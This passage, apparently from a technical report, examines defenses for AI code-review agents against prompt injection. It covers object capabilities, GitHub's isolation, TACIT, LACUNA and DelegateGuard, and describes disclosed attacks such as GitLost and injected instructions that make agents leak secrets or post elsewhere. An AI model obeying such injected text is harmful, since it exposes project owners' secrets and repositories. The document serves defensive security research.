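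The writing jobs start only then, each with the permissions for its own type of action. The job that posts comments can write to issues but cannot change code. GitHub says the agent "does not hold the authority to change" the repository. OpenAI's sample review also posts its comment from a second job, but its first job, unlike the agent's job in Agentic Workflows, has a token that can write to pull requests.

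GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from an agent makes it harder for the agent to be useful. A coding agent needs compilers and other programs, and reinstalling them all in the container would also require allowing more domains. GitHub instead lets the agent see the runner's file system but not change most of it, and hides selected parts.

By default, an integrity filter in public repositories removes content that does not come from owners, members or collaborators before the model can read it. Workflows that respond to pull requests also ignore forks unless the owner allows them. The integrity filter is much like the author filter that stopped all nine attacks in GitInject, and it has the same drawback. An owner who wants automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests has to relax these defaults. A trusted reviewer can instead admit a single item by adding a label, but has to look at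 the item first.

The protection also depends on the rest of the configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection does not cover workflows with direct write permissions or jobs that owners add themselves. It also did not prevent GitLost, where the permissions the owner had chosen allowed both reading the private data and posting the comment.

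The checks on proposed actions are also poorly suited to judging a review. A comment that omits a serious flaw can still be of a permitted type, within the numerical limit and free of secrets. The second agent might notice the omission, but GitHub assigns it to check the first agent's output for leaks, malicious code and policy violations, not to review the stranger's code again. By default, both agents run on the same AI engine, so they may share some weaknesses.

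## How object capabilities answer the confused deputy

Even when an agent is limited to a list of permitted tools or a narrow token, a stranger can still name a resource and have the agent's own authority apply to it. An object capability, by contrast, is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program without the reference cannot even request the resource. Hardy became convinced that programs needed capabilities after the compiler overwrote the billing file, and security researchers have argued about them since.

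### The compiler with two capabilities

In Hardy's solution, the operators give the compiler a capability to the statistics file. The user who runs the compiler gives it another capability to the place where the debugging output should go. The compiler uses the operators' capability when it writes statistics and the user's when it writes debugging output. It needs no file names, and the operating system does not look up what the compiler may open.

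A customer can no longer send the output to BILL, because they have no capability to BILL to give the compiler. The same is true of STAT, even though the compiler itself can write to it. Hardy's earlier repairs failed when someone with legitimate access to the directory wanted output there. With capabilities, that person can pass the compiler a suitable one, and nobody has to change the compiler.

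Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage. He reports, without giving figures, that his company's capability-based systems, including the operating system KeyKOS, were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) shows how capabilities could work on an ordinary computer. When someone picks a document in Microsoft Word's file dialog, the operating system gives Word the file's name, and Word uses the name to open the file. Word could open any other file the user may open in the same way. The operating system could instead open the chosen file and pass Word only the open file. Word could then damage that document but could not touch other files or send anything over the network. The user would not have to do anything new, because picking the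 file already shows which one they mean.

### How a program comes to hold a capability

According to Habitat Chronicles, there are only three ways to obtain an object capability:

- **Creation:** a program that makes a new resource receives a capability to it.
- **Transfer:** another program that holds the capability passes it on.
- **Endowment:** a program's creator gives it the capability from the start, as the operators do with the compiler and the statistics file.

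A program cannot obtain a capability by writing down a resource's name. Anyone can type a file's path, so it is unsafe to treat the path as permission to use the file it identifies.

Miller and colleagues illustrate a further condition on transfer with three programs called Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has capabilities to both. A group of programs with no connection to the outside therefore cannot pass its capabilities out. Miller and colleagues wrote partly to correct critics who had claimed for years that capability systems could not confine authority in this way.

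### Attenuation and revocation

Attenuation means passing on a capability that allows less than the one it was made from. Suppose a program can read and write everything in a file system and needs a helper to read one folder. The program creates an object that holds the full capability but offers only a read operation for that folder, and gives the helper a reference to it. The helper cannot write, because the object has no write operation, and it cannot extract the full capability from the object. The helper could in turn make a narrower object, for a single file, and pass that to another program.

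Revocation uses an intermediate object too. If Alice might later want to end Bob's access to Carol, she gives Bob a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, and keeps the switch that turns it off. Once it is off, Bob still has his reference to the forwarder, but it no longer relays his messages. If Bob has passed the forwarder to a fourth program, that program loses access at the same moment. Miller and colleagues trace this design to 1974.

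A forwarder can also apply conditions. Habitat Chronicles suggests a single-use forwarder, one that expires, and one that records who received it and why. The record matters because the resource accepts a capability from whoever holds it, without checking who is asking.

### Names, keys and references

An access control list belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. The list points from the resource to the users, so programs need a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a name. A capability belongs to the program and points to the resource, so it can serve as both the name and the permission. Miller and colleagues derive several properties from this difference, and two of them matter most for confused deputies.

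Object capability systems have a property called "no designation without authority", which means that naming a resource always conveys the right to use it. Nobody can therefore name a resource they have no right to use and rely on a deputy's permission to reach it. Access lists cannot have this property because the name and the permission reach the system separately.

The other property is "no ambient authority", which means that a program has to select the authority it uses. Any system with the "no designation without authority" property also has this one, because a program that chooses a resource then also chooses the authority to use it.

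Capabilities that work like keys do not necessarily prevent a confused deputy. A key is separate from the door it opens, so someone with a key ring has to choose a key and may try every one until the door opens. A program that did the same could be confused much as Hardy's compiler was. The table compares the models.

| Model | Does naming a resource convey the right to use it? | Must a program select its authority? | Must a program have access to another before passing it authority? |
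|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists | No | No | Not specified |
| Capabilities as keys | No | Yes | No |
| Object capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a safe deputy, but they do not promise that a deputy will never be confused. They say it must still use each capability for its intended purpose. This is harder for a language model, which would have to choose between its capabilities after reading a stranger's text.

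### Close's argument about three parties

In *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, Tyler Close argues that access control lists (ACLs) cannot produce correct access decisions when more than two parties interact, because information needed for those decisions is lost as messages pass from one party to the next.

Close (2009) gave a worked example on a mailing list where developers were discussing a standard for requests between websites. A photo site, a printing site and a storage site work together, and both of the others keep their files on the storage site. A print job should go like this:

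1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
2. The printing site creates an empty file on the storage site, gives the photo site permission to write to it and replies with the file's address.
3. The photo site asks the storage site to copy a photo to that address.

Now suppose that the printing site replies with the address of a different photo, one that belongs to the photo site. The photo site makes the same request as before. The storage site checks who sent it, finds that the photo site may write to its own photos, and overwrites that photo. The storage site received no record that the printing site had chosen the target.

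Close's remedy is to make each address long and unguessable and let the address itself grant access. The printing site then could not name the second photo, because it would not know that photo's address. The messages would keep the same format, and the photo site would need no extra checks.

Web developers already use this remedy for one common attack. A browser automatically attaches a user's login cookies to its requests, so a hostile page can make it send a request with the user's authority. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out that the most popular defense puts an unguessable secret in the legitimate form. The hostile page's request lacks the secret, so the site rejects it.

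Ian Hickson, another participant in the discussion, thought the photo site was at fault for trusting an address from a party that might be hostile. Close asked what check the photo site should have made. The photo site has good reason to accept an address on the storage site, because print jobs go there. It could compare the address with a list of its own photos, but then every site would have to remember to do something similar for every address it received. Hardy had objected to the same kind of fix.

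Stachowiak (2009), of Apple, called the scenario "somewhat contrived". He said that the printing site could simply have been given permission to read the photo, and that most collaboration between websites involved only two parties. Close replied that reading had the same problem, because the photo site could send the address of the printing site's client list and receive a printout of it. Stachowiak doubted that this would disclose anything. But in his improved design, the storage site issued one-time tokens for reading and writing a particular file, in addition to checking who sent each request. These tokens function much like capabilities, so he and Close disagreed mainly about how often such a remedy would be needed.

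Stachowiak's point about frequency is weaker for AI agents. A review agent builds its tool calls from the owners' prompt, the stranger's pull request and the results of earlier calls, so it routinely combines material from several parties. The code host then checks only the agent's token, just as the storage site checked only the sender.

Jonas Sicking objected that developers often send all their requests through a shared library, which could attach the secret to every request, regardless of who chose the target. Close conceded that poor design could undo the protection this way. He recommended permissions as specific as "delete this file", never "delete whatever this request names". An agent's harness that adds a token to every outgoing call creates the same problem as the shared library.

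### Objections to the superiority of capabilities

Capability researchers have often failed to persuade their colleagues. Miller (2003) told supporters in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. A conference also rejected Close's *ACLs don't*.

The most specific objection comes from Leichter (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, who accuses Miller and colleagues of choosing examples that suit capabilities. He gives the example of a rule that only people who currently work in Area 51 may open a certain file. An access list can check, at each attempt, whether the person works there. A capability system would have to give every worker a capability and take it back when they left, so it would need to store the rule and keep reapplying it. Leichter says this amounts to a hidden access list. He also complains that Miller and colleagues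 let capability systems add features to answer criticism but do not consider that access lists could do the same.

Bill Frantz replied that the paper had not added these features, because object capability systems with them had existed since the 1970s. His reply answers the complaint about additions better than the one about Area 51. Open-source projects have many rules of Leichter's kind, such as "Current maintainers may start a review". That rule depends on a membership that changes, and a list of maintainers expresses it naturally.

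Others doubted that the theory would work in real systems. Peter Gutmann wrote that one could "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. *Do capabilities work?* (Laurie, 2015) quotes a developer who had worked with capabilities and found them less effective than their advocates promised. Users kept asking for access lists, and he favored a hybrid, such as a capability with a time limit. Hardy had warned against some hybrids because adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

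Miller (2009) took the strongest position in favor of capabilities. He argued that one serious criticism had remained, which was that capabilities could not record whom to blame for an action, and that a later design called Horton had answered it. If access lists had no remaining advantage, he reasoned, capabilities were simply better. Stachowiak answered that even if capabilities had a real formal advantage, this would not show that access lists were dangerous in a particular case, or that the advantage was large enough to justify switching. The web already relied on cookies and other marks of identity, and he saw no practical plan to replace them.

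These objections apply more to replacing access lists everywhere than to using capabilities inside one review job. A project can keep its list of maintainers to decide who may start a review and use capabilities to limit what the review can read or change. This avoids the problem Hardy raised with hybrids only if the agent has no other source of authority while it runs.

### A reviewer with two references

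A reviewer built this way would hold a read reference to one proposed change and a write reference to one comment thread. Ordinary code written by the project's owners would create both references from GitHub's record of the event before the model reads anything.

The read reference would return the title, the description, the diff and the files in one snapshot of the repository. The model would still specify files by path, but the reference would look up each path only inside the snapshot. By contrast, the file-reading tool in Microsoft's test opened a path outside the repository with the runner's authority, much as Hardy's operating system opened BILL.

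The write reference would have one operation, which posts text to the thread. It would not accept a repository name, a pull request number or a web address, so injected text could not make the reviewer use it to post elsewhere. A check on each call, like ScopeGate's, could also keep comments in the thread, but this reference would not need one because the caller cannot choose a target.

Several of the disclosed attacks depended on authority that this reviewer would not have.

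| Authority the attack used | Disclosed case |
|---|---|
| Running commands that inherited the job's secrets | Guan's attack on Anthropic's security reviewer |
| Reading files outside the repository | Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action |
| Reading private repositories | GitLost |
| Adding files to a branch | The attacks on GitHub's Copilot coding agent |
| Writing to a cache shared with the release job | Khan's demonstration on a copy of Cline's repository |
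| Fetching pages from an approved website | The Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code |

In each case, the attack would fail even if the model followed the injected instruction completely. The stranger could make the reviewer try to read a private repository, but the reviewer would have no reference to it. Some of these agents did more than review code, though. A coding agent has to write to a branch, so it would need another capability, which injected text might misuse. The reviewer's comment would also still contain whatever the model wrote, including any false verdict.

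The protection holds only if the agent has nothing besides the two references. If the harness also offers a tool that runs commands with the runner's rights, the agent regains access to the files, the network and the credentials. The harness also needs to call the model, so it should receive a reference that lets it use the model service without giving it the provider's key.

GitHub's job token covers a whole repository, so the repository's owners would have to create narrower capabilities themselves. A separate program could hold the token and give the agent only the ability to post to one thread, a restriction called attenuation. That program would have to run where the agent could not read its memory or files. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already keeps write permission in a separate job.

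### Narrow tokens in the environment

Code can use an object capability only if it has been given that capability. In contrast, GitHub warns that an action in a workflow can access the job's token even if the workflow never passes the token to that action. Limiting the token's permissions therefore doesn't make it a capability, since any action in the job can still use it.

The token also leaves naming separate from permission. A job with permission to write to pull requests still has to specify which one, and the token works for any pull request in the repository. Narrowing the token's scope only reduces the number of possible targets. Alan Karp, a capability researcher, said in the mailing-list discussion *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026) that least privilege, granting only the permissions a task needs, solves other problems but not the confused deputy. By his definition, a confused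 deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else".

Finally, an agent that can read its token can leak it by including it in a review comment. Anyone who reads the comment can then use the token until it expires. Miller and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems whose capabilities are strings of characters, where a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Close's unguessable addresses are also strings, so an agent that could see one could leak it. Most capability systems prevent this by keeping capabilities separate from data, so that a program that may write text somewhere cannot also write a capability there.

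Cloudflare's Workers platform, which runs customers' programs on the company's network, offers something closer to an object capability. A program receives a "binding", a live object connected to one database or service. The platform keeps the secret key inside the binding, where the program cannot read it, so the program cannot print the key through careless logging or in response to an injected instruction.

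Bindings also prevent a familiar confused deputy attack. Suppose a website lets users enter the address of a profile picture, and a user enters the address of an internal login service. An ordinary server might fetch the page from that service and show it to the user. On Workers, the program can reach the login service only through its binding, so no address the user types will lead there. Cloudflare notes an exception for programs that run in front of a customer's own server.

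In 2024, Cloudflare said that bindings "cannot really be called object capabilities", because one program could not pass a binding to another. Varda (2025), in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, announced that a program can now start a sandbox, run arbitrary code in it and choose which bindings that code receives. These bindings normally connect the code to the program that started the sandbox, which supervises the code and can forward the code's requests to outside resources.

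### Semgrep's proposal for agents

The security company Semgrep has proposed capabilities for agents that work with one another. Its *Security Like It's 1977* (January 2026) describes an addition to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Semgrep reports no tests of the proposal.

Semgrep objects that an agent connected to several services can use all of them at any time. If it has access to email, files and a command line, an instruction hidden in an email can make it run a command. Under the proposal, an agent would request authority for each task. The service would grant only the requested authority that both its own rules and the owner's policy allow, and the agent would have to cite that grant in every call.

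In Semgrep's example, a user asks for a summary of the first quarter's reports. The agent requests and receives a capability to read that quarter's folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the service refuses because the capability covers only reading. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it can first attenuate the capability, limiting it to a single report and a shorter time.

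The sample calls treat capabilities more like keys than like object capabilities. Each call contains a file path and a separate capability identifier, and the service checks whether the two match. The agent selects which capability to use, so a call for one task need not carry the agent's authority for other tasks. But if the agent held capabilities for two folders, injected text could still supply a path in one folder while the agent was working on the other, and a harness that tried each capability in turn would let the call through.

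The protection also depends heavily on who approves the agent's requests. In the example, the agent asks for its capability before it reads the hostile report. After reading it, the agent could ask for permission to delete files and give a plausible purpose, and the service's policy or a person would then have to refuse. The reviewer with two references avoids this problem because the owners' code chooses both in advance, but that is practical only when the owners know what the task will need.

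Semgrep plans to introduce capabilities gradually. Services would at first only advertise the capabilities they offer, then accept them without requiring them, and in the final phase reject calls that don't cite one. In the second phase, a call without a capability would fall back on the agent's ambient authority, so an attacker could bypass the protection by injecting an instruction that makes the agent omit the capability. Even in the final phase, broad "legacy" grants would remain for older software.

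## Capabilities built into the language an agent writes

A harness can have an agent write a short program and check the whole program before running it, instead of checking the agent's requests one at a time. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent writes in Scala 3, a general-purpose language whose compiler rejects code that uses a capability it was not given. Each is an object capability, an ordinary value in the program that the agent's code cannot forge.

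### From tool calls to checked programs

TACIT runs as a server to which an existing agent connects, so the agent itself does not have to be written in Scala. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes a piece of Scala code and sends it to TACIT in a tool call.
2. The compiler checks the code. If it finds an error, TACIT returns the error message and the model can try again.
3. If the code passes, TACIT runs it and returns the output to the model.

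The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's own library.

The check relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala. In most languages, a function's type gives the kinds of value it takes and returns. With capture checking, the type also lists the capabilities the function can use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function with no capabilities in its type, such as `String -> String`, is pure. It can compute a result from its input, but it cannot write a file, send a message or have any other side effect.

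An agent could use ways around the type system to hide a capability from the compiler, so TACIT is designed to compile the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted form of the language. According to Scala's official reference, *Safe Mode*, this mode forbids unchecked type conversions and runtime reflection, which lets a program find and use its own parts by name while it runs.

### File access that ends with a block

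To use files, the agent's code specifies a folder and supplies a block of code that will access it. The library creates a capability for that folder, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends. The type of any file the block opens includes the folder's capability.

The compiler rejects a block that returns a function for reading a file later, which would let the program keep its access after the block ends. The function's type would list the folder capability, but the type of the block's result cannot refer to a capability that exists only inside the block. In tests by Odersky and colleagues, the compiler rejected an agent's code for a similar reason when it returned a list of open files from a block.

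The forwarders that Miller and colleagues described also end access, but they do so at run time, while capture checking finds the leftover reference before the program starts. The compiler cannot tell whether a particular path lies inside the permitted folder, so the library checks each path at run time and refuses any outside it. It checks commands and network connections the same way, against a list of permitted command names or hosts.

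### Secrets that code can process but not reveal

A sandbox cannot stop a leak in which every step is permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a private file and to send text to its model provider, so it can leak the file by sending its contents to the provider. The GitLost attack on private repositories had this form.

TACIT protects secret files with a wrapper called `Classified`. The owners mark certain folders as secret, and reading a file in one of them returns wrapped text that the agent's code cannot unwrap. The code can only give the wrapper a pure function to apply to the text, and the wrapper wraps the result too. A program can therefore count the characters in a secret report, but the compiler rejects a function that also tries to print the report, because printing uses the output capability. Opening a folder needs the same capability, so the function cannot copy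 the report to another file either.

The user still has to see the results. TACIT has a normal output channel, which feeds the model's context, and a secure channel, which goes only to the user's terminal. Both carry the same text for ordinary values. When a program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, but the model receives a placeholder. The wrapper lasts throughout a conversation. If the user asks for a summary of a secret contract and then for the length of the summary, both answers appear only in the user's terminal.

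The model that writes the code cannot produce that summary, since it never sees the contract. Its code passes the wrapped contract to a second model, which the owners trust and run locally. The second model reads the contract without tools, and its answer comes back wrapped.

### The leak test

Odersky and colleagues tested this protection on a sample Scala project with a folder of secrets, including API keys, a database and internal documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, some involving the secrets, such as summarizing a confidential incident report. They combined each task with ten injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were in developer notes or code comments, and others imitated system instructions or error messages.

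In 11 more trials, there was no injection and the user asked for the secrets, openly in five and under a pretext such as an emergency in six. Two models each completed all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. The table shows the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Types on | Types off |
|---|---|---|---|
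| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

With the types off, the two models leaked secrets in 13 trials. Ten of those leaks occurred because the user asked for them, and only three came from injections. All three were with MiniMax, while Sonnet resisted every injection. The totals are therefore a poor guide to code review, where the attacker is usually a stranger whose text the agent reads.

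The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would probably have succeeded more often against the unprotected agents. When the types are enforced, rewording an injection should make no difference, because the compiler checks the resulting code and not the text that prompted it. This is better evidence for the protection than the leak count, because zero leaks in 131 trials is on its own compatible with a leak rate of up to 2.8%, by the formula used earlier for GitInject.

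### The cost in usefulness

The types did not stop the agents from doing their legitimate tasks. In the trials with injections, Sonnet completed 99.2% when the secrets were wrapped and 83.3% when they were not. MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Part of the gap between Sonnet's two rates may come from the test's time and step limits, which Sonnet often exceeded. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

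On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the compiler's error messages and to results in a clearer format. At most 7.9% of the code snippets needed another attempt.

SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub, is closer to what a review agent does. MiniMax solved 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. The researchers suggest that programming depends more on command-line habits that are awkward to express in TACIT's library. They tested only one model, so the difference could be larger or smaller for other coding agents.

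They also adapted AgentDojo's four sets of simulated tasks to TACIT and ran 963 attacks on each of two models, of which one succeeded by the benchmark's count. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and an injected review recommended a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review, which the rules for that task allowed. TACIT's task completion rates varied widely relative to those of CaMeL, a defense that tracks data while the agent's code runs. TACIT completed far more travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.3% against 1.4%) but far fewer workspace tasks with o4-mini-high (52.9% against 81.4%).

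A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence for any defense, because current models resist many of its attacks unaided. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four models with ELBA, a Haskell-based system similar to TACIT. All four resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, even with ELBA's rules turned off.

They therefore ran a harsher test that made the agent follow the injected instructions. Without the rules, between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, none of 735 succeeded on any model. But the agent completed only 294 to 351 tasks with the rules, compared with 494 to 558 without them, because the rules also blocked legitimate actions. When a model read untrusted text, ELBA lowered its privileges to those of the text's source, as David C recommended. TACIT's leak test had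 the narrower aim of keeping marked secrets out of the agent's output, which may partly explain why TACIT reduced task completion less.

### A reviewer that runs builds and tests

TACIT could support a reviewer that only reads and comments. In one example from Odersky and colleagues, the owners let the agent's code use only one document database and one output file. A project could similarly provide only a snapshot of the pull request and a way to post to its comment thread. Code that tried to use anything else would not compile.

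Owners would have to set this up themselves. In TACIT's general-purpose library, the agent's code requests folders, commands or hosts by name. *TACIT*, the manual from lampepfl, the university laboratory that develops the system, lists settings for marking secret paths and blocking file commands, but none for limiting which folders or hosts the code may request. The compiler ensures that access to a folder ends with the block of code that requested it, but does not check whether a review needs that folder.

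The larger difficulty is that reviewers often run builds, tests and version-control commands, which start separate programs that Scala's compiler does not check. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then "degrades to that of the underlying allowlist". They recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

Their two examples of safe commands carry very different risks in a review. One shows the differences between versions of a file, so it only reads the stranger's change. The other, Scala's build tool, can execute the change because a project's build instructions and tests are code. A stranger who wrote that code would not need to influence the model. GitHub's rule for `pull_request_target` forbids running a fork's code for this reason. It would be safer to build and test the change in a separate job without secrets and give the reviewer only the results.

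Command allowlists are also hard to enforce. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 error in Claude Code, in which the permission check examined only the first of several joined commands. They also note that checking a command's text does not reveal what an interpreter does after it starts. TACIT's strict mode blocks common file commands because they would bypass the file capability, but a permitted build tool can still handle files without using that capability.

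Build and test results can also contain injections, so it helps to have one agent read them and another edit code. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a sub-agent (a second agent that does part of the work) that can run tests but cannot edit source code, so an instruction in the test output cannot make it add a backdoor. In TACIT, an agent could similarly give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject code that needed more. Odersky and colleagues leave a full test of this to later work.

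Several of TACIT's other protections would need care on a runner:

- **Secret files:** the owners have to list the paths that hold secrets. TACIT would return an unlisted file, such as one left behind by a cloud login step, as plain text.
- **Secure output:** the secure channel assumes that a user is at the terminal. On a runner, terminal output normally goes into the job's log, so the owners would have to send this channel somewhere private.
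- **Other tools:** most agents come with their own tools for files, commands and web pages. lampepfl advises turning these off, because an agent that keeps them can act without going through TACIT.

Not everything can be wrapped. *Safe Scala an introduction*, an article by the software consultancy VirtusLab, points out that agents are useful because they can read and understand files, so owners cannot classify too much. To review a diff, for example, the main model has to receive it unwrapped, along with any instructions the stranger put there.

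### The compiler, the library and the second model

TACIT treats the main model as a possible attacker, but it has to trust the compiler, its own library, the software that runs the checked code and the second model. An error in any of these could undo the protection.

Capture checking is still experimental, and users have found errors in it. In the forum discussion *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user reported that the compiler accepted code it should have rejected. One reply noted that the compiler would even have let the function be declared pure, and Odersky proposed a fix. Such errors matter for TACIT because the wrapper relies on the compiler to recognize pure functions.

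Mathematical proofs reduce the risk of errors in the rules. Researchers have proved the core of capture checking sound, with a computer checking each step. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a proof, checked in Lean 4, for an extension that sorts capabilities by kind. These proofs cover a formal model of the language, so the compiler's code could still contain mistakes. Odersky and colleagues also say that safe mode needs a further proof that it provides the promised guarantees.

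Safe mode is new to Scala, introduced as an experimental feature in version 3.8.3. In March 2026, TACIT still used a separate program that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, though lampepfl planned to switch to the official safe mode. A pattern search can miss a forbidden feature written in an unexpected form, and text-based rules for commands have the same weakness.

TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines of code, few enough for a person to review. Its developers can mark a module as safe even if it uses features that safe mode forbids, but they must then verify the module themselves. The Scala reference gives the example of an email module that asks the user before sending. The compiler can force the agent to use that module, but it does not check that the module asks the user.

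The second model must not carry text from one request into the next, and TACIT's types cannot enforce this. A secret document might also contain an injection. The second model has no tools to act on it, but it could still write a misleading summary.

TACIT also does not cover side channels, such as a program whose running time reveals something about a secret. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) reports that security exercises have used frontier AI models to find exploits against TACIT.

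### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also by TACIT's developers, places the model's code inside the owners' program. A programmer leaves a gap in the program and specifies the task and the type of result. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it as if the programmer had written it there.

The new code can use only what is in scope, meaning the variables, functions and tools available at that point in the program. With capture checking and safe mode turned on, the scope works as the agent's list of permissions. If the network capability is not in scope, code that reads a file cannot send its contents over the network, even if the agent follows an injected instruction to do so.

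The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the subtraction never runs.

Zhao and colleagues also sketch a code reviewer. The programmer can leave the whole review to the model, or write ordinary code that selects the risky files and has the model write a note on each. In the second version, a stranger's text might influence a note, but it could not make the model skip a file, because the ordinary code chooses the files.

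LACUNA let through slightly more AgentDojo attacks than TACIT. Seven of 949 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 949 with o4-mini-high. The researchers note that the protection depends on how narrow the scope is, so it does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs.

LACUNA also reduced usefulness more. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That loss of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. On one set of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code that this model wrote. Rejected code can't do harm because it never runs, but a project that chose a cheap model for its reviews might therefore get few of them finished.

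## Capability tokens and data labels enforced outside the model

TACIT and LACUNA protect agents whose models write Scala, but most review agents make ordinary tool calls. A project can keep such an agent and have a separate program hold the capabilities and check every call against them. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for agents that pass part of their work to other agents.

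### The grant and the check

In one of the paper's five sample workflows, a code-reviewing agent has a finding about an embargoed vulnerability (a flaw the project has not yet made public) and asks a specialist agent to rewrite it for a review comment. The specialist works under a grant, a record with seven parts. Tran-Truong and colleagues specify the label and the sink for this workflow. The other entries below follow their more detailed example of a contract summary.

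| Part of the grant | What it records | Possible entry for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The agent that may use the grant | The specialist |
| Purpose | The task the grant serves | Rewriting a finding, as part of the code review |
| Labels | The kinds of data the holder may move | Embargoed vulnerability |
| Operations | What the holder may do with the data | Transform and transmit |
| Sinks | Where the data may go | The repository's review comment |
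| Depth | How many more times agents may pass the authority on | 0 |
| Revocation | Whether anyone has canceled the grant | Not canceled |

A capability in DelegateGuard is an unforgeable identifier that refers to one grant. If the capability came from another agent, it also refers to the capability it was made from. The monitor keeps the grants in a table that the models cannot edit.

Before the specialist can use the data, it must send the monitor a proposal. The monitor checks that the specialist holds the grant and that the stated purpose falls within the granted one. It also checks that the grant covers the operation, the sink and every label on the data, and that nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from. If any check fails, the monitor refuses the proposal and logs the reason.

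Suppose a comment in the code tells the specialist to send the finding to an outside web address. The model may propose doing so, but the address is not among the sinks, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor only compares entries in lists, which takes one to two microseconds, without interpreting the comment or assessing why the model proposed the action.

Like those in Semgrep's proposal, these capabilities work more like keys than like object capabilities, because the agent still names a destination. If a grant covers two sinks, an injected instruction could make the agent send data to the wrong one.

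### Delegation and revocation

An agent can make a grant for another agent only from a grant it already holds. With *L*, *O*, *S* and *d* for the labels, operations, sinks and depth, the monitor requires:

- *L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent)
- *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent)
- *S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent)
- *d*(child) < *d*(parent)

The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's. A child grant can therefore be narrower than its parent's but never broader. An agent whose depth is zero cannot delegate. If an injected instruction made the reviewing agent request a helper with access to an outside address, the monitor would refuse to create the helper's grant.

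Revoking a grant also revokes every grant made from it. Agent systems often put tasks in a queue, so a maintainer may cancel a review while the specialist's task is still waiting. When the specialist later tries to post its comment, the monitor follows the chain of grants back to the first, finds the revoked grant and blocks the comment.

### Tests on five workflows

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested code review alongside email, calendar, contract and customer-record workflows. The attacker's text reached the agent through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacker's goal was to make the agent send data outside, create a broader grant or act after cancellation. Combining the five workflows, three channels and three goals gave 45 attacked cases, each paired with a legitimate action that the monitor should allow.

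With scripted proposals, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The researchers call this a conformance check because every attack attempted something outside its grant, which any correct version of the monitor would block. They also ran the monitor over 517,401 real emails without an error, but it checks only labels, so the emails' wording could not affect the result.

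Two small open models then chose the actions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. Larger models would probably have proposed it less often, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model.

In a longer test of 90 runs, agents using Qwen2.5-7B could exchange messages, see why the monitor had refused an action and retry once. They proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows (84%) without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 (20%) with it. The agents completed every legitimate task with DelegateGuard in place.

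All nine remaining leaks were in code review, which had exactly nine attacked cases (three arrangements of agents across three channels). DelegateGuard's average of 0.20 therefore combines failure in every code-review case with the prevention of every leak in the other four workflows.

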